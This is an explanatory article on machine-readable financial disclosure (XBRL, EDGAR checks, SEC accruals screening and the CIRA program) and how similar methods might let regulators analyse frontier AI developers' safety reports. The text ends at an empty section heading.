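# Machine-readable disclosure and regulator data analysis for frontier AI safety reports

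## What is a machine-readable disclosure, and what could a regulator do with one?

A disclosure is information that a company gives to the public or a regulator about itself, often because the law requires it. It is machine-readable when software can process it directly, without a person retyping or interpreting it. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the country's securities markets, adopted rules requiring public companies to file their financial statements in machine-readable form, and its staff analyze the filings with software. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also publish reports on the dangers of those systems and the precautions they take, but these reports are largely prose. If the companies put the same facts into a standard structure, a regulator might be able to examine them with some of the methods the SEC uses on financial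 statements, though it is unclear how many of those methods would work on AI safety reports.

### One fact in two forms

Suppose that an imaginary company, Acme, writes in a PDF: "Third-quarter revenue rose to $4.2 million." A program can copy those characters out of the file easily enough. It then has to work out which months the third quarter covers, since companies start their financial years at different times, and whether Acme counted revenue before or after refunds. A person settles such points from context or by turning to another page. (A language model often can too, which complicates the case for labels.) The same fact in labelled fields might look like this:

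| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Filer | Acme's registration number |
| Item | Revenue after refunds, as a published dictionary defines it |
| Value | 4200000 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Period | 1 July 2026 to 30 September 2026 |

Each detail that the reader had to supply is now recorded separately, so a program can compare the figure with last year's or a competitor's without guessing. In US company filings, the labels are called tags, the dictionary is called a taxonomy, and the standard that links them to the figures is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language).

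US law defines data as machine-readable when they are "in a format that can be easily processed by a computer without human intervention", provided that "no semantic meaning is lost" (44 U.S.C. 3502(18), quoted in the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data*, 2026). A computer can easily process a spreadsheet with 4.2 in an unlabelled cell, but the spreadsheet doesn't meet the definition because nothing in the file shows that the figure is revenue, in millions of dollars, for one quarter. A PDF does count as data in the legal sense, because the neighbouring definition of data covers recorded information "regardless of form" (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018).

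Filers tag checkboxes and whole blocks of narrative text as well as numbers. SEC rules require tags on companies' descriptions of how they manage cybersecurity risk, a subject much closer to AI safety than revenue is. SEC staff have a tool that tracks how a company changes its footnotes from one period to the next. A tag on a paragraph lets software find that paragraph in every filing and mark what is new in it, but someone still has to read it and decide whether the precautions it describes are any good.

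### Who files, and what

Companies file with the SEC through EDGAR (Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval), an online system that receives about 4,700 filings a day, according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. Anyone can search it for free. Companies regularly file an annual report, Form 10-K, with audited financial statements, and a quarterly report, Form 10-Q. They file three 10-Qs a year, and the 10-K covers the remaining quarter. An independent accountant must review the statements in a 10-Q but need not audit them, according to the SEC's proposed rule *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). In the same document, the SEC estimates that 5,976 companies have to file 10-Qs.

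The proposal would let those companies report twice a year instead. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that it overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms. The SEC concedes that companies are harder to compare when they report at different intervals, which would be a problem for any scheme that relies on comparing reports.

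A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact definition varies by law. As the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

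Two kinds of document from these companies matter most to a regulator. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold of danger. Developers began publishing these policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to adopt them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the time METR, a group that evaluates AI models, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also covers twelve developers. It gives each one 65 scores, 780 in total, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to compare a dozen prose documents carefully.

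A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, giving its tests, results and safeguards. A regulator will often want to read it alongside the framework, to compare what the developer promised in advance with what it reports doing for that model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for such documents on the grounds that developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and that officials without this knowledge cannot choose sensible goals or rules for regulation.

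### Three jobs for software

Structured data makes it easier for a regulator to test one filing, check it against another source, and screen many filings at once. Staff could do all three with prose filings, but more slowly.

Validation uses automatic rules to check that a single filing is complete and internally consistent. One free rule for financial filers flags negative values in items that cannot be negative. EDGAR can also recalculate many filing fees from tagged figures, so SEC staff no longer have to check the sums by hand and filers can correct mistakes before they submit. An AI system card might have fields for the number of tasks attempted (40), the number solved (12) and the success rate (30 per cent) in a test of hacking skill. A rule could divide 12 by 40 and reject a card that gave the rate as 3 per cent, or one that left the field for attempts blank. Such a failure nearly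 always indicates a real error, though often a mundane one. The rule needs no information from outside the filing, so it works as well for one filer as for thousands.

A cross-check compares the same fact in two documents or from two sources. SEC staff, for instance, read investment funds' machine-readable holdings together with other data to judge whether the funds comply with the law. An AI regulator could compare the developer's 12 out of 40 with an independent laboratory's result for the same model, or with the threshold in the developer's own framework. If the laboratory reported 22 out of 40, the regulator would have reason to ask about the gap, but the gap would not yet show that the developer misreported anything. The laboratory may have tested a later version of the model, or allowed ten attempts at each task where the developer allowed one. Fields for the model's version and the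 number of attempts would let the regulator rule out such explanations quickly. With prose reports, it might have to write to both parties and wait for replies.

Screening is a statistical test that software runs over many filings to choose which ones people should examine. It flags outliers, which are values far from those of similar filers or from what a statistical model predicts. SEC staff already scan the fund industry for funds with particular holdings, exposures or risk measures. A screen for outliers might flag a fund whose reported returns are unusually smooth for the assets it holds. For AI, a regulator could screen for a developer whose models refuse dangerous requests far more often than other developers' models do. That developer may have written an easy test, or it may have built the best safeguards in the industry. An outlier is therefore only a reason to look closer, and it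 is informative only if there are enough similar filers to show what is normal.

### Format, definitions and truth

California's Office of Emergency Services runs the portal through which developers send the state confidential safety reports. Its publication *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* says that developers' voluntary reporting is not always consistent or sufficient, and calls for "standardized, and objective reporting". Such wording may mean that every developer should file in the same format, use the same terms to mean the same things, or tell the truth. A reporting scheme can achieve one of these without the others.

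A common format puts the same kind of fact in the same place in the same kind of file. It is the easiest of the three to specify. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Management* notes that it is only one of several kinds of data standard in federal law.

Common definitions take more work. Two developers may each fill in a field called "success rate" for the same hacking test, but one gives the model a single try at each task, while the other gives it ten and counts the task as solved if any try succeeds. A model with an independent one-in-ten chance of success on each try would score about 10 per cent under the first rule and about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10) under the second. Even though the files have the same format, a regulator could not tell from that field which developer's model was better at hacking. Reporting periods can also differ. California asks large developers for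 a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, so two developers' summaries may cover different periods.

Definitions are still a problem in financial reporting after many years of practice. A company that finds no suitable tag in the official dictionary may create its own. Custom tags fit the format but lack a shared meaning, and SEC staff can filter for them in a viewer. Definitions also differ between agencies. In August 2024 the SEC and eight other federal bodies proposed common identifiers for basic items such as companies, places, dates and currencies, so that data from different regulators could be combined. By June 2026 the SEC had voted to establish the final version.

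A correctly formatted figure can still be false. Suppose that Acme's revenue was really $3.6 million. A field that holds 4200000, with the right label, unit and dates, passes every rule that checks only that field. It also meets the statutory definition of machine-readable data, which requires that the data keep its meaning, whether or not it is true. To establish whether figures are true, the financial system relies on auditors who examine the annual accounts, accountants who give the quarterly ones a lighter review, executives who must sign certifications, and investigators. Structured data can help them because software can easily check whether a figure is consistent with Acme's cash, its debts and next quarter's report. But if a company falsifies all of these consistently, the software will find no contradiction.

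### From thousands of companies to a dozen developers

If all 5,976 companies file three quarterly reports and one annual report, the SEC receives nearly 24,000 reports a year, and their main figures are in money and follow shared accounting rules. Twelve AI developers reporting every quarter would produce 48 reports a year, on a subject that has no unit like the dollar. Which of the three jobs carries over from financial reports to AI safety reports?

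Validation and cross-checking do not depend on the number of filers. Validation requires someone to decide first what a complete safety report contains. Cross-checking requires a second source, such as an independent test or the developer's own earlier statement, and enough detail to confirm that both describe the same thing. Screening is the hardest to apply, because a dozen companies with different models and different tests give a poor picture of what is normal. However, a regulator with so few filers also has less need to screen. The SEC screens because its staff cannot read 24,000 reports closely, but a modest office could read 48.

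## How does XBRL turn a financial report into data that software can check?

An imaginary company, Northfield, files a quarterly report with a table headed "in millions of dollars". The first line of the table reads "Revenue 1,250". Anyone who opens the report in a web browser sees an ordinary table, but the file behind it contains something like this:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="Q3-2026"
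  unitRef="USD" scale="6" decimals="-6"
  format="ixt:num-dot-decimal">1,250</ix:nonFraction>
```

This is Inline XBRL, the version of the standard that US companies now use. The browser displays only the 1,250. Software that collects filings uses the rest of the markup to turn that number into a database row.

### The parts of a fact

In XBRL, a tagged item is called a "fact", whether or not it is true. The `name` attribute links the fact to an entry in the taxonomy. Here "us-gaap" identifies the taxonomy of US accounting terms (GAAP means generally accepted accounting principles), and "Revenues" is the entry for total revenue.

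The `contextRef` attribute points to a record elsewhere in the file, called a context, which gives Northfield's SEC registration number and the first and last days of the period, 1 July and 30 September 2026. Many facts can share a context, so the filer enters the details once. A context can also limit a fact to one part of the company. If Northfield earned $400 million of its revenue in Europe, that figure would have the same revenue tag plus a label for Europe, which XBRL calls a member. A program that ignored members might add the $400 million to the total and count it twice. The `unitRef` attribute points to a record for the unit, which is US dollars here and would be dollars per share for earnings per share.

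The remaining attributes concern the number itself. The `format` shows that the comma separates thousands, since in some countries it marks the decimal point. The `scale` of 6 means that software should multiply the printed number by 10^6, which gives 1,250,000,000. The `decimals` value of -6 means that the figure is correct to the nearest million, so the true revenue lies between $1,249.5 million and $1,250.5 million. `scale` and `decimals` are easy to confuse, but only an error in `scale` changes the figure itself.

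The resulting database row holds Northfield's registration number, the Revenues tag, the two dates, the currency, the value 1,250,000,000 and the precision.

### Definitions and sums

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards, maintains the GAAP taxonomy. Each entry has a readable label, a definition and references to the accounting rules behind it. Readers can click on a tagged figure to see its definition and links to the relevant guidance, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*.

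An entry also has properties that only software is likely to use. The entry for revenue specifies an amount of money over a period, while the entry for cash in the bank specifies an amount on a single day. A program can therefore reject revenue measured in shares, or a cash balance dated to a whole quarter, without knowing anything about Northfield.

Some entries are related by arithmetic. For example, gross profit equals revenue minus the cost of revenue (what the company spent to make or buy what it sold), so revenue has a weight of +1 in that relation and the cost of revenue has a weight of −1. A filer includes the relations that apply to its own statements. Software then multiplies each figure by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with the total the filer reported.

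Suppose that Northfield's cost of revenue was $800 million and its gross profit $450 million, and that whoever tagged the report forgot to set the scale for revenue:

| Item | On the page | Correct values | Values with the scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,250 | 1,250,000,000 | 1,250 |
| Cost of revenue | 800 | 800,000,000 | 800,000,000 |
| Reported gross profit | 450 | 450,000,000 | 450,000,000 |
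| Revenue minus cost | 450 | 450,000,000 | −799,998,750 |

The page looks correct because the reader still sees 1,250 under a heading marked in millions. In the database, however, Northfield's quarterly revenue is $1,250, and the sum is off by $1.25 billion. Davies' *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data*, a law firm's note on the SEC's plan to adopt Inline XBRL, lists recurring errors that SEC staff had found, including a similar one in which amounts that should have been in millions were in billions. Some filings also left out the arithmetic relations, which leaves software with no sum to test.

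The check has to allow for rounding. If Northfield's exact revenue was $1,250.4 million and its exact cost $800.6 million, its gross profit was $449.8 million. A table rounded to the nearest million would show 1,250, 801 and 450, but 1,250 minus 801 is 449. Software can use the stated precision to check whether rounding could explain the discrepancy. Here it could, because the rounded revenue and cost allow a true difference anywhere between 448 and 450, and a reported gross profit of 450 could be as low as 449.5.

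The numbers can also add up when every one of them is wrong. If the filer forgot the scale for the whole table, revenue would be $1,250, cost $800 and gross profit $450, which is still correct arithmetic. To catch that error, software needs to compare the table with a figure from somewhere else, such as Northfield's revenue in the previous quarter.

### Custom tags

Suppose Northfield also sells subscriptions to a weather-forecasting service and decides that no entry in the taxonomy fits this income. It can add its own entry, such as "nfld:ForecastSubscriptionRevenue", and submit it with the report. The new tag has a name, a label and a place in Northfield's arithmetic, so the totals still add up. Sometimes a company has no good alternative, because a standard taxonomy can't cover every kind of business.

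The tag is of little use for comparison, though. A program that searches for subscription revenue across the industry will miss Northfield's figure unless someone first works out that the custom tag belongs in the search. If ten competitors each invent a tag for the same kind of income, the database will have ten items with one company in each. Northfield may also rename its tag next year, which would break the comparison with its own earlier figures. A total of the standard subscription tags can therefore mislead, because it would leave out Northfield's income without any sign that something was missing.

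Custom tags can also go unchecked, because a rule that works from a list of standard entries won't test an entry that only one company uses. The problem would be worse if filers used custom tags to avoid an awkward comparison, but they could also create many of them simply for convenience. According to Davies, SEC staff counted unnecessary custom tags among the recurring errors.

### Checks before a filing is accepted

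Wrong signs are a common error, and they show why even a simple rule requires some knowledge of accounting. Accountants often print a number in parentheses when the reader should subtract it, so Northfield's interest expense of $30 million might appear as (30). The tag already means "expense", so the correct value is positive, and −30 would mean that Northfield's lenders had paid it $30 million. XBRL US, a nonprofit that promotes the standard, explains that it is an error to make the value negative merely because of the parentheses.

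Some items have to allow negative numbers, so banning them everywhere would not work. XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* gives the example of net profit and net loss, which share a single tag whose value is positive for a profit and negative for a loss.

XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015), a rule that took effect in January 2016, lists the taxonomy entries that should never be negative, and software looks for values below zero in those entries. It skips a fact whose context includes a member that could make a negative value legitimate. For example, the fact might sit in a column that cancels out sales between a company's own divisions, where negative revenue is normal. This one rule checks thousands of entries, according to XBRL US, and the set had 138 rules for US accounts by its 26th release. Deloitte's *FASB Staff Issues Proposed 2023 DQC Rules Taxonomy* (2022) describes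 another rule in the set, which covers the opening and closing balances of the cash flow statement. Ordinary XBRL sums compare figures for the same period, so they can't link the cash at the start of a quarter to the cash at the end.

Filers can run these rules for free before they submit a report. EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, also runs its own checks, and the SEC's filer manual divides the results into warnings and errors. EDGAR accepts a filing that produces only warnings but suspends one with an error, which the company must correct and resubmit. XBRL US works with the SEC to build its rules into EDGAR, which already warns about certain negative values in test filings. Filers must then consider whether the warning is a false positive, according to XBRL International's *XBRL US DQC offers guidance on warnings in SEC test filings*.

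EDGAR is stricter about fees. A company that registers securities for sale pays the SEC a fee based on the value of the offering. At an imaginary rate of $150 per million dollars, an offering of $200 million would cost $30,000, which EDGAR can check from the tags. The SEC adopted the tagging requirement in 2021, and it has covered all filers since 31 July 2025, as JD Supra's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits* notes. At first EDGAR only issued warnings about bad fee data, but since 16 March 2026 it has suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete data (XBRL US, 2026). Breaking a rule with "must" in the SEC's fee guide causes a suspension, while breaking one with "should" causes a warning, according to Toppan Merrill's *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions*. SEC staff still have to do any review by hand in some cases, such as when a filing refers to an older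 one without tags.

Treating the two kinds of rule differently makes sense. Only one fee is correct for a given offering and rate, so EDGAR can reject any other. A negative value may be unusual but correct, and rejecting it would force the company to misreport. A regulator of AI developers would have to sort its own rules the same way. It could reject a system card whose success rate contradicts its own counts, but if a model did worse on a test than its predecessor, the regulator should only ask the developer about the result.

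### Tags on words

XBRL handles prose in two main ways. A text block tag goes around a whole passage, while a yes/no tag, or flag, holds the value true or false. In Inline XBRL, a filer can attach a flag to ordinary words. If Northfield writes "We hire outside firms to test our defenses", it can put a text block tag around the passage containing that sentence and a flag with the value "true" on the sentence itself.

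The SEC's cybersecurity rules of July 2023 use both, and they are the nearest financial precedent for tagging an AI safety report. They require a public company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages serious cyber risks, which managers are responsible, and how the board oversees them. Flags record, among other things, whether the company:

- has made cybersecurity part of its general risk management
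- uses outside assessors or consultants
- has a process for risks that come from its suppliers
- has suffered, or is reasonably likely to suffer, material harm from cyber threats

The rules also require a company to report a material incident on Form 8-K, the form for important current events, within four business days of deciding that it is material.

A safety framework could have similar yes-or-no fields, such as whether outside experts test a model before release or whether a named executive can stop the release. A regulator could then list every developer that answered no and go straight to the passages in which the others explained their yes. But the answers would reveal little about quality, because a company that hires a consultant for one afternoon and a company with a permanent team of outside testers could both truthfully answer yes. If nearly every company answers yes, the regulator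 still has to read the text to tell careful companies from careless ones.

There is only thin evidence that tagged data has helped the SEC with cybersecurity disclosures. SEC staff report that investigators analyzed machine-readable data in an inquiry into these disclosures, which led to charges against four companies in October 2024, all of which settled. But companies only had to start tagging the cybersecurity sections of their annual reports for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, so the new tags can hardly have contributed. Investigators were presumably using other tagged data, but the SEC does not specify which.

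### From web forms to joint standards

The SEC's first machine-readable forms were simpler than XBRL. In 2005 it began to require certain disclosures in XML, a general-purpose format for labelled data. It often uses XML for forms on which every filer reports the same items, and filers can usually type their answers into a web page that converts them to XML. A regulator that wants a dozen AI developers to answer the same forty questions may not need anything more complex.

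Financial statements vary more from company to company, and the SEC adopted XBRL for them in 2009. Companies published the normal report and attached a separate, tagged copy of the data as an exhibit. The two versions could disagree, and according to Davies, SEC staff suspected that the separate exhibit caused errors. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags in the document that people read. The largest companies had to switch in June 2019 and the last group in June 2021.

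By June 2026, 43 of the 55 forms and schedules that contain disclosures under three central provisions of securities law required some machine-readable data, and the other 12 had none. The count makes coverage look more complete than it is, because it includes forms on which very little must be tagged. On Form S-8, which companies use to register shares for their employees, the SEC requires tags only on the fee exhibit.

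Congress has tried to extend the approach to other financial regulators through the Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022 and required nine federal agencies to agree on joint data standards. FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* reports that the agencies missed the original deadline and issued the final rule in June 2026. The rule adopts the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company the same way everywhere, so software could match what Northfield told one regulator with what it told another.

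According to a summary by XBRL US (2026), the rule calls for formats that are searchable, have an open licence or no owner, and come with schemas and machine-readable definitions of each item, all "to the extent practicable".

The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but it changes no reporting requirement "without further action by the agencies", according to the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026). Each agency must still adopt standards for its own forms, and these must take effect within two years of the joint rule. A consultant who works with the agencies told FedScoop that some of them might "drag their heels". If the agencies use all the time they have, the project will have taken more than five years to reach actual filings, even though it is required by law. A scheme for AI would involve fewer filers, but it would have no established accounting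 terms to build on.

### Fewer reports, fewer facts

Congress has asked for more structured data, but the SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports would produce less of it. Under the May 2026 plan, a company could file one report on a new form, the 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. If every eligible company did this, the annual total would fall from about 24,000 reports to about 12,000. The new form would still have tags, and companies could file the first ones in August 2027, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. The SEC previously required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it switched to quarterly ones in 1970.

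MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5 per cent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August. People who write such letters are not a random sample of investors. However, in a survey of 2,500 analysts by the CFA Institute, a professional body, 70 per cent also opposed letting companies choose or change how often they report. XBRL US (2026) cites the survey in its own letter against the plan, and has an interest in the outcome because it advocates tagging.

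The dates in each XBRL fact would help software compare companies that report at different intervals. If Northfield reported every quarter and a competitor every half-year, a program could add Northfield's first two quarters and compare the sum with the competitor's figure. It could not split the competitor's figure into quarters that the competitor never reported, because a half-year's revenue of $2,400 million might be two quarters of $1,200 million, or one of $1,600 million followed by one of $800 million.

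## How does the SEC search filings for unusual accounting?

EDGAR's automatic checks cover facts with one right answer, such as whether revenue minus costs equals gross profit. But much of a company's profit depends on estimates, and no rule can reject an estimate when several others would be equally reasonable. To find companies that may be using estimates to make their results look better, SEC economists check whether the gap between a company's profit and its cash flow is unusual for a company of that kind.

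### Profit without cash

Accountants record revenue when a company earns it, which may be months before the customer pays. Suppose that Halden, an imaginary pump maker, delivers $5 million of pumps in December and receives the money in March. The $5 million counts as December revenue. Costs can also be recorded later than they are paid. If Halden pays $200 million for a factory that will last twenty years, it deducts $10 million from its profit in each of those years.

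Adjustments of this kind are called accruals. A company's total accruals for a year are its profit minus the cash from its operations. Accruals tend to cancel out over time, because the expected cash eventually either arrives or doesn't. A company that inflates its accruals this year therefore reduces its profit in a later year.

Some accruals leave little room for choice, because Halden knows what it delivered in December and at what price. But it has to guess how much of the money its customers owe they will never pay. If they owe $200 million and Halden lowers its guess from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, its profit rises by $4 million and its cash doesn't change. Accruals that depend on such judgements are called discretionary. Craig Lewis (2012), then the SEC's chief economist, pointed out in his speech *Risk Modeling at the SEC* that "earnings management" covers both aggressive choices that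 the accounting rules permit and fraudulent ones that they don't. An analyst can't tell from a high figure for discretionary accruals which kind of choice a company made.

### Estimating what is normal

Companies do not report which of their accruals are discretionary, so researchers estimate them. The usual method is the modified Jones model, a later version of a model by the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones. It predicts the accruals that a company would have in the ordinary course of business and treats the rest as discretionary:

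```
accruals / A  =  a × (1 / A)
              +  b × (change in revenue − change in receivables) / A
              +  c × fixed assets / A
              +  residual
```

A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. Dividing by it puts large and small companies on the same scale. Receivables are money customers owe, and fixed assets include factories and machines. The researcher runs the regression separately for each industry and year, so a, b and c describe how accruals behaved among, say, machinery makers in 2025. The residual is the estimate of discretionary accruals.

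A growing company normally holds more inventory and has more business in progress, so b is usually positive. Fixed assets lose value every year, which lowers profit without using cash, so c is usually negative. The first term allows for a fixed dollar amount of accruals that doesn't depend on the company's size.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Halden began the year with assets of $1,000 million and has fixed assets of $400 million. Its revenue grew by $180 million and its receivables by $80 million, and the difference, $100 million, goes into the second term. For its industry, b is 0.10 and c is −0.08, and a is set to zero to keep the sum short.

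| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of growth | 0.10 × $100m | +$10m |
| Effect of fixed assets | −0.08 × $400m | −$32m |
| Expected accruals | $10m − $32m | −$22m |
| Reported accruals | | +$60m |
| Unexplained (discretionary) | $60m − (−$22m) | $82m |

The unexplained $82 million is 8.2 per cent of Halden's opening assets. Halden would stand out in an industry where most companies are within 3 per cent of their expected figure.

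Halden's reported $60 million might consist of $80 million in extra receivables and $30 million in extra inventory, minus a $10 million increase in its own unpaid bills and $40 million of depreciation. The receivables, the largest item, could have grown because Halden recorded sales that never happened, which nobody will pay for, or because it won new customers by giving them six months to pay instead of three. The model produces the same $82 million in both cases.

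The treatment of receivables makes such confusion more likely. Jones's original model counted all revenue growth as normal, so it tended to miss invented credit sales. The modified version subtracts growth in receivables from the normal part, which makes invented sales easier to detect but also makes an honest company that is growing quickly on credit look more suspicious. Arnold's *Automated Detection in SEC Enforcement* gives nearly the same example: a company offers longer payment terms, reasonably expects to be paid, and still shows unusually high earnings for its cash flow. The difference becomes clearer over time, because Halden's real customers will pay next year, while receivables from invented ones will stay on the books until Halden writes them off or hides them elsewhere.

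Researchers can also find the company in the same industry and year with the return on assets closest to Halden's, and subtract its discretionary accruals from Halden's. If that company's accruals were 7 per cent of assets, Halden would be left with only 1.2 per cent of assets. This removes some of the effect of Halden's success, but it also hides manipulation if the matched company is manipulating its accounts too. Dechow et al. (2011) note that concerns about bias in measures of discretionary accruals go back at least to 1995.

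### The Accounting Quality Model

Lewis announced in his December 2012 speech that SEC economists were building their own version, the Accounting Quality Model. He accepted that many academics thought the standard models often failed to identify earnings management reliably. He also worried about false positives, which cause trouble for wrongly flagged companies and waste both their time and that of the staff who investigate them.

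The standard method leaves everything it can't explain in one residual, including bad luck and ordinary noise. According to Lewis, the SEC's model took data from the filings of all registered companies and added a large set of factors that might explain the discretionary part itself. Suppose the model linked $50 million of Halden's $82 million to such factors and treated the other $32 million as noise. Halden would then rank below a company of the same size whose entire $82 million went with known warning signs. (This simplifies the statistics, because adding factors would also change the other coefficients.)

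Lewis divided the factors into "risk indicators", which are directly associated with earnings management, and "risk inducers", which give managers a motive for it. He gave several examples of indicators:

- accounting policies that produce high profits for shareholders while the company uses other methods to keep its taxable income low
- a high proportion of deals that the company keeps off its balance sheet
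- a change of auditor, or a delay in publishing results

Lewis's inducers included a loss of market share and lower profits than competitors. A company in that position might be tempted to report some of next year's profit early, especially if its managers expect the trouble to pass. But plenty of companies report a bad year honestly, so a model that gives much weight to motive will flag some of them. Off-balance-sheet deals have the same weakness as a warning sign. Lewis acknowledged that the vast majority of companies that use them do so for legitimate reasons, even though many of the largest accounting scandals involved them.

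The general design and these examples are public, but Lewis did not give the complete list of factors, their weights, or the score at which the SEC would take an interest in a company. SEC officials who described the model at a later accounting conference also declined to reveal its formula, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The secrecy is reasonable because a company that knew the formula could adjust its figures until its score looked ordinary, but it also means outsiders can test only the academic models. Lewis said his staff had repeated the usual academic test, which measures how well a model predicts SEC enforcement actions, but he gave no results.

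He planned for staff who review filings to use the scores to prepare, for investigators to use them to decide where to look, and for staff who receive tips to use them to check whether a tipster's claim fitted the company's figures. He also said that it was "far from" the case that his team had built a model that could detect fraud.

### From one score to a dashboard

By 2015 the SEC had expanded the model into the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program, or CIRA. In FEI Daily's interview *DERA, CIRA, and XBRL at the SEC* (2015), Mark Flannery, Lewis's successor as chief economist, described CIRA as the earlier model "on steroids". CIRA kept the accruals measure and added others, for a total of about 100, including standard financial ratios, growth, shareholder returns and information about the board. Staff could use any of these measures to compare a company with a group of similar companies.

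More measures make it easier to distinguish explanations that look the same in a single score. If Halden's receivables had jumped while its stock of unsold pumps grew and its competitors' sales fell, the SEC would have more reason to ask questions than the $82 million alone provides. But a hundred measures also produce many accidental outliers. If each one flagged the most extreme 5 per cent of companies, the average company would collect five flags even if none had done anything wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations deserve attention, and Flannery said that the tool was useless without expert staff.

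CIRA's data came mainly from commercial databases, with some XBRL figures added. Flannery expected the share of XBRL data to grow as the SEC collected more years of it. XBRL also covered companies that the commercial databases tended to leave out. It had allowed the SEC to publish financial statements as data for about a third more companies, most of them small. Small companies get less attention from analysts, so extra coverage by a regulator could be especially useful.

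Enforcement staff also used the program. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s renewed focus on accounting fraud* names two groups that drew on it, a task force on financial reporting and a center for quantitative analysis, both of which the SEC announced in July 2013. In 2016 the SEC's head of enforcement spoke of CIRA as a way to detect problems early, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016).

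The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress lists three tools that its staff built for machine-readable filings, and CIRA is not among them. That doesn't show that the agency has dropped it, since the report covers tools for the SEC's own tagged data and CIRA relied largely on data that the agency bought. The three tools do different jobs:

| Tool | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| Filer Profile | See a company's main financial and audit data on one screen, with potentially high-risk items highlighted and links to the sources |
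| Financial Statement Query Viewer | Search tagged numbers and text, compare them across companies and periods, and share searches with colleagues |
| iView | Read a tagged filing, chart its figures over time, compare them with benchmarks, and sort them by scale |

An accountant looking into Halden, a pump maker, might see in Filer Profile that the company had changed its auditor. She could then compare its receivables and revenue with those of other pump makers over five years in the Query Viewer, and use iView to see how Halden had rewritten its note on payment terms. These tools save her a lot of searching and copying. But the SEC's descriptions suggest that, apart from the highlighting in Filer Profile, she mostly has to know what to look for.

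Sorting by scale helps staff catch scale errors like Northfield's, which would otherwise make a company look like the most extreme outlier in its industry. Such errors remain common, according to Liz Dunshee's account of an SEC panel, *How DERA Helps with Rulemaking (and More)* (2026). The SEC's economics division has about 170 people, most with doctorates. The agency's AI task force has also worked on analyzing the tone of the prose in filings.

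### What happens to a flagged filing

A flag has no legal effect. Usually the next step, if there is one, is for an accountant to read the filing. The SEC's Disclosure Review Program reads public companies' filings. It has just under 300 staff and covers more than 7,400 companies. *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) is the SEC Office of Inspector General's audit of how the program chooses what to read.

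By law, the program must review every company at least once in three years. For 7,400 companies that comes to about 2,470 reviews a year. Staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in the 2023 and 2024 financial years, or nearly 3,350 a year, so they had some capacity left for companies that they chose because of risk. The law tells them to consider companies that:

- have made material corrections to past results
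- have an unusually volatile share price
- are among the largest by market value
- are emerging companies with unusual ratios of share price to earnings
- significantly affect a whole sector of the economy
- raise any other concern that the SEC considers relevant

An odd accruals score would come under the final item. Most reviews cover the financial statements and related disclosures, and only a few cover the whole report. If the accountant thinks more information could make a material difference to investors, she can send the company a comment letter. She might ask Halden why its receivables grew so much faster than its revenue, and how much of the money it has collected since the end of the year. The SEC later publishes these letters. The matter may end there if the company answers well, but a poor answer can lead to better disclosure, corrected accounts or a referral to the enforcement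 division.

Arnold, an economist at a consulting firm, expected the SEC to prioritize anomalies that greatly affect a company's value, since it can't pursue them all. He also thought it would look for combinations of signs. High revenue growth means little by itself, but it is more suspicious after years of stagnation, during an industry slump and without a matching rise in cash. He advised companies to explain such anomalies in their filings before the SEC asks. This can save everyone time if the explanation is honest, but a dishonest company can also prepare a plausible one.

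The program's records are too thin to show how often software leads to a review. Only one of its nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen companies for extra reviews. The program's guidance on the six legal factors had been a draft since May 2017 and covered only market value. The SEC Office of Inspector General noted, for example, that the guidance did not define a "significantly" volatile share price. Managers agreed to require staff to record their reasons and planned to make the change by February 2026.

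Many staff were also doubtful about automation. In a survey answered by 109 of 274 employees, only 22 per cent said software could do all or part of the filing process, while the rest said it could not or they didn't know. Yet when asked to explain, more than half of those who replied suggested something to automate, such as gathering financial ratios. They seem to have objected mainly to letting software make judgements. In 2022, a contractor recommended machine learning for parts of the work, and many of its proposals were still under consideration in June 2025.

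### The missing fours

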